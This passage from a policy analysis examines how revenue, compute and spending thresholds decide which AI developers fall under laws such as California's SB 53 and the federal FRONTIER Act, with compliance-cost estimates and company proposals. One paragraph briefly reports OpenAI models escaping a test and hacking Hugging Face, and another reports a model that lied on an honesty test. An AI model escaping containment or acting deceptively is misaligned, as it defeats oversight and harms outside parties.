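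The CSIS method is better because it applies both conditions, but it can count only models whose compute outsiders have estimated. Its result omits Anthropic, although Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for the law. Either at least one Anthropic model is above the threshold and absent from Epoch AI's list, or Anthropic complied without being sure it had to. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, treats the choice of which companies to cover as a design decision California still faces.

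In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog, made the first public allegation of a violation. It accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. According to Gallagher, OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure that kind of autonomy, and two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, did not find the wording ambiguous. The allegation is not a finding by the attorney general.

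Gallagher describes lapses at two other companies. When Google released an improved version of its Deep Think reasoning mode in February 2026, it pointed to safety tests of an older model. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Gallagher suspects was the model behind the improvement. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released one that lied 71.9 percent of the time, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. SB 53 had not yet taken effect when xAI released the model.

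All of these companies are rich or have rich affiliates, but this is weak evidence that rich companies are more careless. A watchdog can accuse a company of breaking its framework only if the company has one, and the law doesn't require smaller developers to have one. A startup without a framework could therefore do no testing and not face this accusation.

### What would count as evidence

The incident that drew the most attention to SB 53 in 2026 happened at OpenAI, which has very high revenue. OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, and the company then asked California to strengthen the law, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This slightly supports the link between revenue and capability, since OpenAI's income helps pay for models that can do such things. It doesn't support the argument from use,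 because the models were in testing, and a laboratory with no customers could have run the same test with a similar model.

Giving the same tests of dangerous capabilities to every model trained with more than 10^26 operations would provide better evidence. If developers with more than $500 million in revenue consistently had the more dangerous models, even when training compute was similar, revenue would help predict risk better than compute alone. It would help very little if a developer with little revenue matched those models within a few months.

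Incident records could test the argument from use. They would support it if most serious incidents came through products with many paying users and the damage grew with the number of users, and weaken it if incidents came mainly from internal use, downloaded models or developers with few customers. Researchers would also need to compare incidents per model and per user, since a company that releases ten models will probably have more incidents than a company that releases one.

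There may be too few developers to settle statistically whether revenue tracks risk. With eight companies, the correlation between revenue and a measure of risk would have to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. With five, it would have to exceed about 0.88. Legislators might learn more from a single well-documented case, such as a laboratory with no revenue whose model can help to make a biological weapon.

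California's reporting, as it stands, will not allow a comparison of risk between developers in the higher and lower revenue tiers. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, using only anonymized and aggregated information. Developers in the lower tier don't have to submit risk assessments, so the state will know most about high-revenue companies. The office could count incidents separately for each tier, but with so few developers, even that might reveal which company had an incident.

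## How the revenue test divides the burden between large and small firms

Whether or not revenue tracks risk, it determines which developers do most of the compliance work. Much of this work costs about the same at any size. A developer has to write a framework, plan for incidents and train its staff whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Economists call such an expense a fixed cost. If a company spends F a year on compliance in general and a further v on each of its n frontier models, and has revenue R, then

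share of revenue spent on compliance = (F + v × n) ÷ R

The economic case for an exemption is that equal duties take a much larger share of a smaller company's revenue, since one developer may have a thousand times the revenue of another but only five times as many frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a high threshold to spare startups and reduce regulation's pressure toward market concentration. In *More on SB 53*, Neil Chilson grants that the exemption may keep the law from shielding established companies from competition, and that it could encourage newcomers to attempt very large training runs.

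Chilson also gives the standard objection that imposing different costs on firms for the same activity distorts the market. An exempt developer can undercut a covered one without being any better at its work. The exemption also allows equally dangerous models to reach the public with different precautions. The size of the market distortion depends on how much compliance costs.

### What compliance might cost

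The closest published cost estimates concern other rules or an earlier version of the RAISE Act. The most detailed is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which estimated the cost of complying with a draft article of the European Union's AI Act. The article was stricter than SB 53 and required technical documentation, a quality management system and evaluations involving independent experts.

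| Cost per model | Model trained with 10^24 operations | Model trained with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluations | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Share of the investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

A hundredfold increase in training compute raises the compliance cost by only 72 percent, so most of the cost is fixed. The estimate of internal costs assumes five extra staff for three months at 10^24 operations, and a third more time for each tenfold increase in compute. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, which gave it a reason to show that they would be cheap, but it also raised its estimate by assuming San Francisco salaries and a second external evaluation after a failed first one. The percentages are small partly because they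 divide the compliance cost by the price of buying the chips. A cost of €1.4 million is about 1 percent of the $139 million assumed earlier for renting them.

Rinehart (2025), a critic of the RAISE Act, arrived at lower numbers in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* by asking leading language models to read the bill and estimate the hours of work it would require. The estimates were 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers that Rinehart quotes from a California study in *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S*, the first year would cost between $108,000 and $283,000. The estimates of hours are guesses based on a version of the bill that, by Rinehart's account, still required audits. Companies that hire outside lawyers would pay several times that hourly rate.

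Official estimates are uncertain too. Under President Biden, the federal Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers of advanced models and estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, which works out to 333 hours each, or about $34,000 at the same wage. Three trade groups called the total much too low, and the head of a payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year, roughly 17 to 24 times the $34,000 figure.

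*How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated the cost of compliance for a high-risk AI system at about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterwards. The next table expresses several of these estimates as shares of revenue, with euros converted at an assumed $1.10. The last row is an illustration, using the team of twenty safety specialists from the previous section.

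| First-year cost | At $50 million in revenue | At $500 million | At $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $283,000 (Rinehart, upper end) | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.0006% |
| $600,000 (German estimate) | 1.2% | 0.12% | 0.0012% |
| $1.56 million (The Future Society, one model) | 3.1% | 0.31% | 0.0031% |
| $10 million (illustration) | 20% | 2% | 0.02% |

A company with $50 billion in revenue will probably have more than one frontier model, but even ten at $1.56 million each would cost only 0.03 percent of its revenue. For a company with $50 million in revenue, the costs in the published estimates would be a nuisance but survivable, while a full safety team would cost a fifth of its revenue. The laws do not require a team of any particular size, so the burden depends on how much a developer promises in its own framework.

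The higher percentages cited in the debate usually describe much smaller systems. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that the EU's Act could increase the total cost of an AI system by as much as 17 percent. For a $139 million training run, 17 percent would be about $24 million, roughly fifteen times The Future Society's figure for a model of that size. A percentage calculated for a cheap system does not apply to an expensive one when most of the compliance cost is fixed.

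The extra cost is lower still for companies that were already doing the required work. In its letter of support, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalize practices it and many other frontier companies already follow. A new developer has to build them from nothing. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) lists the tasks, including taking stock of the company's models, documenting how it manages risk, monitoring for incidents and training staff on whistleblower rights. The law firm advises developers approaching the thresholds to start well in advance. A company that follows this advice will bear part of the cost while still exempt.

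Fines also take a larger share of revenue from the smallest companies in the upper tier. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer at the threshold and 0.002 percent for one with $50 billion in revenue.

The charge for New York's new office could have the same effect. The act, as published by the New York State Senate, calls for "pro rata shares" but gives no formula. Suppose the office costs $5 million a year and there are eight large developers, one with $500 million in revenue and seven with $50 billion each. Equal shares would cost the smallest developer $625,000 a year, more than some estimates for all its other compliance work. Shares based on revenue would cost it about $7,000.

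### What happened at France's 50-employee threshold

A size threshold can also create a cliff effect, where a firm chooses to stay just below the line because its costs would jump if it crossed. Chilson cites the standard example of France, where many labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate the cost of rules that apply from 50 employees. They started from a model by the economist Robert Lucas in which better managers run bigger firms and the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases. In France, an unusual number of firms clustered just below 50 employees, with a gap just above. They inferred the cost of the rules from this clustering, since a manager who gives up more growth to stay below the threshold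 must expect a higher cost from crossing it. The estimated cost was equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour, which would be about €55,000 a year for a firm with 60 employees paid €40,000 each.

The damage to the whole economy is much less certain. In an earlier version of the study, which used data from 2002 to 2007, Garicano and colleagues estimated the loss at less than 1 percent of GDP if wages could adjust freely and more than 5 percent if they could not fall. In both cases, they found that workers lost most and small firms gained.

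Other economists have reached different figures for the same threshold. François Gourio and Nicolas Roys estimated in 2014 that the rules cost a firm about one average employee's yearly salary when it first crossed the threshold, plus a payroll tax of 0.04 percent. They modelled the main cost as a single payment, which can deter a firm from crossing without burdening it every year afterwards. In 2022, Philippe Askenazy and colleagues compared firms' declared headcounts with payroll records and found much less bunching just below the threshold in the records. Some firms seem to have reported 49 employees while employing more. If so, they gave up less growth than the declared figures suggest, and estimates based on those figures are too high.

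A later study by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen is closer to the concern about AI. It found that firms just below the threshold were less likely to innovate, and estimated that the rules reduced economy-wide innovation by more than 5 percent. All the estimates of total loss rely on a model of what firms would have done without the threshold, which nobody can observe.

### Whether AI developers would stay below $500 million

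A developer gains from holding its revenue at $500 million only if compliance costs more than the profit it gives up. If compliance costs K a year and the company keeps a share m of each additional dollar of sales as profit, crossing the line pays off once revenue exceeds the threshold by

K ÷ m

At an assumed margin of 20 percent, a developer needs $7.8 million in extra revenue to cover The Future Society's cost estimate of $1.56 million, or $50 million to cover the $10 million safety team. Only a developer whose revenue would otherwise fall between $500 million and about $508 million, or $550 million in the costlier case, therefore has a reason to keep its revenue below the threshold.

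A fast-growing company soon passes through this range. The developer in an earlier section that triples its revenue every year reaches $1.08 billion in 2029. Staying at the threshold would save it a cost of perhaps $10 million, but it would have to turn away $580 million in sales and, at the same margin, $116 million in profit. Many AI companies lose money, so their margins may be lower or even negative, but their investors pay for growth. At an assumed valuation of 20 times revenue, giving up $8 million in sales would reduce a company's value by $160 million.

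The French result is therefore a poor guide to real growth among AI developers. A firm with 49 employees may grow by one or two people a year, and its owner can decide not to hire. A successful AI developer may double in size in months, and its revenue depends on its customers as well as its own decisions.

French firms' apparent underreporting may be a better guide. A developer on track in December for $505 million in annual revenue could postpone a $6 million contract until January and stay in the lower tier for another year at almost no cost. This would work only if it were already very close to the threshold, and the postponed revenue would count toward the next year's total.

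Companies have more reason to stay just below the compute threshold than the revenue threshold. A company with $5 billion in revenue that has never trained a frontier model goes from no duties to the full set when it crosses 10^26 operations. If it plans a run of 1.05 × 10^26, cutting the run by 5 percent keeps it outside the law, barely changes the model and saves about $7 million in computation at the earlier price. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers may have an incentive to keep models just under a compute threshold, and that investigating this would take companies and regulators a lot of effort without improving safety.

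Researchers will struggle to test any of this as they did in France, where they could compare the numbers of firms at each size. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so one company with $490 million in revenue would not show that firms limit their growth to stay under the threshold.

### Subsidiaries and investors

The affiliate rule is meant to stop a rich group from placing its AI work in a small company. Its effect depends on the meaning of "control", which SB 53 does not define, according to AGORA's copy of the law. The law's definition of an affiliate closely follows a federal securities rule, which defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through voting shares, a contract or other means. A court could adopt that definition. Federal banking law is stricter and treats anyone with 25 percent of a class of a bank's voting shares as controlling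 the bank.

The next table lists hypothetical developers, each with a frontier model and $50 million in revenue of its own. The results assume that a court adopts the securities meaning.

| Who owns the developer | Likely tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A retailer with $20 billion in revenue owns all of it | Upper | The retailer controls it |
| A cloud company with $200 billion has 30 percent of the votes and appoints one of seven directors | Probably lower | The investor has influence but probably not control |
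| The same cloud company has 30 percent of the votes but appoints four of seven directors | Probably upper | The investor can direct the company |
| The developer's majority owner also controls a company with $480 million | Upper | Both are under common control and earn $530 million together |
| Two groups with $10 billion each own half | Unclear | Each can block the other |

The test can understate or overstate a developer's resources. The cloud company may have put $5 billion into the developer, while the retailer may give its subsidiary very little. The banking definition would move the developer backed by the cloud company into the upper tier, but it would also move up a startup whose largest investor is passive.

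The rule also affects when a developer becomes large. A developer that grows on its own doesn't become large until January. If a company with $60 billion in revenue buys it in June, the natural reading is that it becomes large on the day of the purchase, because it now has an affiliate whose revenue in the preceding year was above the threshold. A large company that wants access to a startup's models therefore has a slight reason to take a minority stake instead of buying it outright. The saving is probably too small to decide a deal worth billions, but it could influence how many board seats an investor asks for.

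New York's disclosure statements, which list owners, can help officials check which companies belong to the same group. But a startup that wrongly believes its main investor doesn't control it will consider itself small and not file a statement, so officials will need another way to find the mistake.

### Splitting a company or hiring another one

The revenue test combines affiliates' revenue, so a developer with $900 million in revenue could not leave the upper tier by splitting into a laboratory and a sales company unless its owner also gave up control of one of them.

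Ball and Ramakrishnan point to tools from other areas of law for dealing with more elaborate schemes. Courts can "pierce the veil" between a company and its owners when the owners abuse the separation, and bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies. In labour law, the integrated enterprise test can treat nominally separate companies as one employer. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such tools would work even better for AI, because so few companies can claim to be at the frontier that attempts to evade the law would be obvious.

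Training compute is easier to split between affiliates than revenue, because the affiliate rule adds up revenue but not operations. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and its sister company improves it with 4 × 10^25 more. The result is a frontier model, but neither company has used more than 10^26 operations itself. If the law counts only a developer's own compute, which is the narrower reading of the disputed definition, neither is a frontier developer. New York's law addresses this scheme better than California's SB 53 because it defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53's own list of definitions doesn't include that phrase.

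Chilson notes that size thresholds can also favour big buyers who outsource the regulated activity to smaller parties. A bank with $20 billion in revenue might pay a startup with $40 million in revenue to train a model just above 10^26 operations. The startup would be the frontier developer, with only the basic duties, and the bank would use the model without having trained it.

At current prices, the startup could take on only a few of these contracts a year before losing its exemption. It has to charge at least what the computation costs, and its fees count as revenue, so four runs at $139 million each would take it past $500 million. If the price of a run falls to $16 million, it could complete 28 in a year and still be exempt. The bank might also pay a cloud provider directly, which would keep the cost out of the startup's accounts, but the bank would then face a dispute over which of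 them "used" the computing power. If the contract lets the bank direct the startup's management, the two may count as affiliates.

### Who thinks they gain

Anthropic, which has the heaviest duties under SB 53, supported exempting smaller companies, so companies' positions on the bill cannot be explained simply by incumbents wanting regulation to keep out newcomers. Anthropic also wrote that laboratories could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete, and that the bill would create "a level playing field". That argument is in tension with its support for the exemption, because the bill levels the field only among developers above the revenue threshold.

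New York Assembly Member Alex Bores makes a similar case for common standards in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, arguing that when a competitor skips safety steps and reaches the market first, the others feel pressure to do the same. His argument is persuasive for large rivals, but it also counts against any exemption that covers a serious competitor. An exempt firm's advantage may come more from speed than from avoiding compliance costs. If a developer earning $600 million a year has a framework that requires a month of tests before release, it could lose $50 million in sales by waiting, far more than the tests are likely to cost. An exempt rival with a similar model can release it immediately.

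The three business groups that asked for SB 53 to focus on model risk instead of developer size also sought changes that would have made the rules cheaper for every company the bill covered. In their letter, reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

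Startups were divided. The committee's list of supporters includes small AI companies such as Elicit and Scorecard, which had little to lose because neither is known for training frontier models. Investors in startups were more hostile. Tech Brew (2025) reported that venture capital firms were lobbying against the RAISE Act, although its spending test at the time exempted most young companies. The firms may have been concerned about companies they hoped would grow past the threshold, or may have doubted, as Chilson does, that the exemption would last.

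Entrants gain little from the exemption at today's prices. The Future Society estimates that the full duties would add about 1 percent to the cost of a $139 million training run, so a newcomer that can afford the run can also afford compliance. If the price of the run falls to $16 million and the compliance cost stays the same, the duties would add about 10 percent. The exemption therefore helps entrants most if training becomes cheap enough for small firms to cross the compute threshold.

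## Spending tests and scheduled revision as alternatives

Sales are a poor guide to how much AI research a company does. Alphabet would pass the revenue test even if it had no AI laboratory, while a laboratory funded by investors may never pass it. A spending test instead measures how much a company spends on AI. Lawmakers could also keep the present tests and revise the thresholds as the technology changes. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 combine parts of both approaches.

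### Covering companies that spend $1 billion a year

On July 7, 2025, the same day that Anthropic suggested its first revenue figure, Ball and Ramakrishnan published sample wording for a law with no compute threshold. The law would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Spending counts only if it goes toward models trained on broad data, and if the intended or foreseeable result is a model that can reason at least about as well as a typical person. Ball and Ramakrishnan call the wording illustrative. Legislators could choose another amount, count only spending on computation, or require a company to meet two conditions instead of one.

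The main argument for a spending test is that a law aimed at companies can avoid questions that a law aimed at models has to answer. Suppose a developer uses a model above the compute threshold to discover a better design, then trains a second model with that design and far fewer operations. A compute-based law has to settle whether the second model is covered because the first was, and whether it matters that human researchers did half the work. Or suppose a model keeps learning while customers use it. If all of that computation counted as training, almost any popular model would eventually cross the threshold. A spending test covers the company in both cases, regardless of how officials would have counted the operations.

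The state laws also require a report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, so developers have to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could instead disclose, at regular intervals, any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in its models, along with any risky decision it makes in between. They add that some dangers do not come from a particular model, such as a foreign government stealing a secret training method or a badly vetted employee sabotaging a laboratory's safety systems.

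A spending test alone would solve the problem that Anthropic's disclosure raised. A rich laboratory that never trained a model above 10^26 operations would still have duties, because it would spend billions on research. A revenue test alone would also cover that laboratory, but it would cover thousands of retailers and hospital systems too, few of which spend $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI.

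Part of this advantage depends on what a covered company has to do. If a law covered companies based on their spending but required them to assess only models above 10^26 operations, the efficient laboratory would have almost nothing to assess. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe the reverse arrangement, in which a company comes under the law by training one model above 10^26 operations and then has duties covering all its risky activities. They think this could be a sensible intermediate step. California could adopt it by extending the framework to a large developer's smaller models, without changing the revenue test.

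They worry most that a spending test would miss dangerous models from companies behind the frontier. At the rates assumed earlier, matching a two-year-old frontier model costs about $1.6 million in computation, roughly a six-hundredth of the proposed spending threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading companies would still pose risks. They add that even the danger from biological weapons might be worse at the frontier, because the best models could carry out more of the work themselves. For companies behind the frontier, they consider a second set of rules aimed at a particular kind of risky system, but they expect this to work only while few firms can build one. After that, governments might have to restrict who may possess or use powerful models. They worry that such restrictions would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They are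 more confident about protecting critical infrastructure against attacks that use AI.

This is a good argument for having a spending test but a weak one for relying on it alone. It gives no reason to prefer a revenue test, though, since a small imitator with little money to spend will usually have few sales too.

### Which dollars count

A spending test avoids counting computing operations, but officials must instead decide which expenses count and how to value them. Suppose a laboratory pays $700 million for computation and $100 million in salaries, and gives its researchers shares worth $300 million. It has spent $800 million or $1.1 billion, depending on whether the shares count. An investor might also provide part of its investment as credits for its own cloud service, and officials would then have to decide what the credits were worth.

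Shared equipment causes a similar problem. If a company buys chips for $2 billion and uses them 60 percent of the time for research and the rest to serve customers, $1.2 billion counts as research spending. If it can argue that the true figure is 40 percent, the amount falls to $800 million.

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording, whether spending counts also depends on the purpose of the work. A company that trains models to drive cars can plausibly claim that it isn't trying to build general reasoning, but a chatbot developer can't, and robotics falls somewhere between. Disputes over purpose would involve few companies, though, and would matter only to those near the threshold. A laboratory that spends $6 billion a year would exceed $1 billion under any reasonable method of counting.

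### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Congressional proposals first used revenue tests and then switched mostly to spending tests. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It kept the 10^26 threshold and the states' $500 million revenue test for large developers. It also added a lower revenue test, under which a company with a frontier model would count as a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws have no revenue condition for frontier developers in general.

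On July 23, the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It drops the $50 million condition for frontier developers and creates two higher tiers based on totals for a developer and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months.

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Average spending per year |
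|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No condition | No condition | No condition |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | $333 million |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | $3.3 billion |

The large-tier threshold is therefore about a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion a year. A laboratory that spends $400 million a year from its founding would reach the large-tier threshold after 30 months but would never reach theirs.

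According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill would require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents and to publish a report that includes risk assessments when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The state laws require only large developers to publish risk information. Under the bill, a large developer would also have to publish and follow a framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo a yearly audit. A very large developer would have to retain a licensed outside organization to continually judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough.

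The new test sorts companies differently from California's. The bank in the earlier example, with $20 billion in revenue and one outdated model that cost $16 million to train, falls in SB 53's upper tier. Under the FRONTIER Act it would have only the basic duties, unless it spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year and earns $200 million would be in the lower tier in California but in the large tier under the federal bill.

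The bill also responds faster to growth, because the totals are calculated on the first day of every month. The developer that earns $40 million in 2026 and $700 million in 2027 would pass the bill's $50 million mark by February 1, 2027, if its sales that year were spread evenly. SB 53 would not treat it as large until January 2028. Under the bill, the developer would still have to meet the spending condition, and it would then have 90 days to publish a framework.

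The bill counts spending on any kind of AI, which is broader than Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition. A carmaker that spent $3 billion on self-driving software and trained one small frontier model would count as a large frontier developer. The total also includes spending on security and evaluation, so a developer just below $1 billion could stay out of the large tier by testing its models less. Lawmakers could remove that incentive by excluding such spending from the total.

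### The laboratory with no revenue

Suppose a laboratory has used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model. It spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research, including $300 million on training, and it releases and sells nothing.

The June draft would not have treated this laboratory as a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act would, but the laboratory would stay in the basic tier however much it spent, because it lacks $50 million in revenue. Since it releases nothing, it would have no transparency reports to publish, and its main regular duty would be to report incidents. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend its work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the model were used only internally. But the Secretary would first have to learn about the risk, and the laboratory, unlike large developers, would not have to report risks from internal use.

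The $50 million revenue condition has no clear purpose. A company counts as large only if it also spends $1 billion, so ordinary startups would be exempt anyway. The condition adds an exemption only for companies that have spent that much on AI but have almost no customers. In the top tier, the $5 billion revenue condition likewise exempts only developers that have spent $10 billion or more.

### What the sponsors said

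Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the bill, explained the use of spending in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). He said that tying coverage to large investments in AI research would focus the bill on a handful of companies and let smaller innovators avoid "unnecessary federal red tape". Representative Scott Peters said that advice from researchers, experts and civil society had improved on the first draft, and that the revisions were meant to make the bill reflect how the technology works and where it is going.

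Franklin's reason is the same one California gave for its revenue test, and it doesn't explain why spending is better. Peters may have had the thresholds in mind, but he didn't mention them. Trahan's summary describes the higher tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures", which suggests that the sponsors see revenue as secondary, but it doesn't explain why they kept revenue as a test.

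The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a record from early September, lists no action after the day the bill was introduced, when the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

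If the bill did pass, it would also matter for the state tests, because it would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations for catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws it targets.

### Proposals from companies and advocates

Three of the largest developers published their own plans in June 2026, and they disagree about whether a developer's size should matter. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that have trained a model above 10^25 operations and meet either a $500 million revenue condition or a $1 billion spending condition. The spending condition would cover a laboratory with no sales, and the revenue condition would cover a company with many customers and a modest research budget. Unlike SB 53, the framework would adjust the revenue figure for inflation.

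Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes an industry-funded regulator under federal supervision, with no revenue or spending test for membership. Every company that has developed a frontier model would have to join. Google calls a bare count of operations "both over- and under-broad", but would accept 10^26 as a first criterion until experts write a standard based on capabilities. Google's parent would exceed any plausible revenue or spending threshold, so Google loses nothing by leaving one out, whereas a startup with a frontier model would have to join on the same terms as Google.

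OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends building a federal law on the three state laws. It refers to large frontier developers and "specified capability thresholds" but gives no number for either, and it promises to avoid unnecessary barriers for startups. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) fairly objects that the plan doesn't explain how it would keep this promise. A startup that reaches the threshold would still have to get through audits and evaluations, and whether that keeps newcomers out depends on where the threshold is set and who pays.

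In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a test based on training costs. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million in the past year on training AI models. The spending test resembles the original RAISE Act's test of computing costs but counts only a single year.

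At the earlier price of $139 million for 10^26 operations, a company that has just completed such a run meets ARI's money condition through that run alone. After a year of the assumed price falls, the run costs $90 million, and the condition exempts companies that do little other training. After five years, a developer would need seven runs of that size in one year to meet it. The test therefore keeps small firms exempt as computation gets cheaper, as the revenue test does. It also stops covering a company that trains a dangerous model and then spends a year selling it without training much else.

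The next table shows how each proposal would treat the invented laboratory with no revenue.

| Proposal | Compute condition | Money condition | Laboratory with no revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million, for the upper tier | Basic duties |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | None | Research spending over $1 billion a year | Covered |
| Great American AI Act draft | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $50 million, or $500 million for the upper tier | Not covered |
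| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 | Revenue and spending over 36 months, for the higher tiers | Basic duties |
| Anthropic | Over 10^25 | AI revenue over $500 million, or research spending over $1 billion a year | Covered |
| Google | 10^26 at first | None | Covered |
| OpenAI | No figure | No figure | Unclear |
| ARI | At least 10^26 | At least $100 million on training in the past year | Covered |

If the same laboratory had used 5 × 10^25 operations, only Ball and Ramakrishnan's test and Anthropic's would certainly cover it. Most of these proposals cover only developers that meet both a financial and a compute threshold, so changing the financial measure does not make up for a compute threshold that is too high.

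### How the four measures compare

The next table compares the four measures on SB 53's three criteria for a definition (early determination, simplicity and outside verifiability), and on how much each measure relies on forecasts and how well it fits the risk.

| | Training compute | Revenue | AI research spending | Training spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early determination | Good, since developers plan runs in advance | Mixed, since last year's figure is certain but future sales are not | Good, since companies set their own budgets | Fair, since the cost depends on the price of computation |
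| Simplicity | Poor, because of disputes over which operations count | Good, since most companies already calculate it | Fair, since companies must separate AI research from other work | Poor, because of disputes over both operations and prices |
| Outside verifiability | Poor | Good for listed companies, fair for private ones | Fair for listed companies, poor for private ones | Poor |
| Reliance on forecasts | High, for prices, methods and the source of capability | Low for methods, but it assumes frontier work soon earns money | Moderate, since it assumes dangerous work stays expensive | Fairly high, since it assumes that training dangerous models stays expensive |
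| Fit with risk | Fair, and getting weaker | Weak for capability, better for use | Fairly good at the frontier, poor for cheap imitators | Fair, but it misses research that makes training efficient |

Revenue is the simplest test to apply and the easiest for outsiders to check. Listed companies publish their revenue every quarter, but they usually report research spending as one total that doesn't separate AI from other work. A private laboratory may publish neither, but journalists and investors follow its sales closely. If the Department of Technology considered only how easy a definition is to use, it could reasonably keep the revenue test.

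Research spending matches the risk more closely than revenue does, mainly because laboratories spend the money before they have a product, even if they never sell one. Spending is a better sign of internal research, which needs no customers, but a worse sign of how many people use a model. Anthropic's proposal addresses this by accepting either measure. A company can also predict its own budget more easily than its sales, so it would know earlier whether a spending test applied.

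The laboratory with no revenue shows where SB 53's criteria conflict. Its status under the revenue test is simple to determine early and easy to check, because it sells nothing. But excluding it from the upper tier is a bad result if its model is among the most dangerous in the world. SB 53 also directs the department to keep the upper tier aimed at "well-resourced" developers, which a laboratory spending $1.2 billion a year plainly is. The department could use that instruction to recommend adding research spending as a second way to qualify.

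### Changing the thresholds on a schedule

Lawmakers can also hedge against bad forecasts by planning to correct them. California's Department of Technology will make yearly recommendations, the first due by January 1, 2027, and can suggest different compute or revenue thresholds or other measures. Unlike the revenue test, this review can correct under-inclusion as well as over-inclusion, at least in principle.

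The review is slow, however, because the department can only recommend changes. If the Legislature passed a bill in 2027 adopting the first recommendations, the new definitions would normally take effect in January 2028. Suppose the bill set the compute threshold at the amount needed to reach a certain capability in January 2027. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, developers would need only a sixth of that compute to reach the same capability when the law took effect, and a thirty-sixth by January 2029, when the next revision could begin.

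The department could allow for this by recommending a lower number than current evidence supports, but then it would be forecasting again. An automatic formula also depends on a forecast. If a law cut the threshold sixfold every year and efficiency rose only threefold a year, the threshold would be eight times too low after three years.

The department also needs evidence to decide whether the compute threshold is too high, but companies below the threshold do not have to report anything. It will therefore have to rely on outside tests, academic research and what companies choose to disclose, as Anthropic did in December.

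New York's new office can write rules, but an agency with this power can usually only clarify a definition, not change a number that the legislature wrote into it. The office could probably make the thresholds easier to apply by settling how to count synthetic data or discarded training attempts, or whether a developer's revenue includes the share that a cloud company keeps.

The federal proposals vary more. The June draft followed California, with yearly recommendations starting in January 2028. Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. ARI proposes that the regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and adjust it as it becomes a worse guide to capability.

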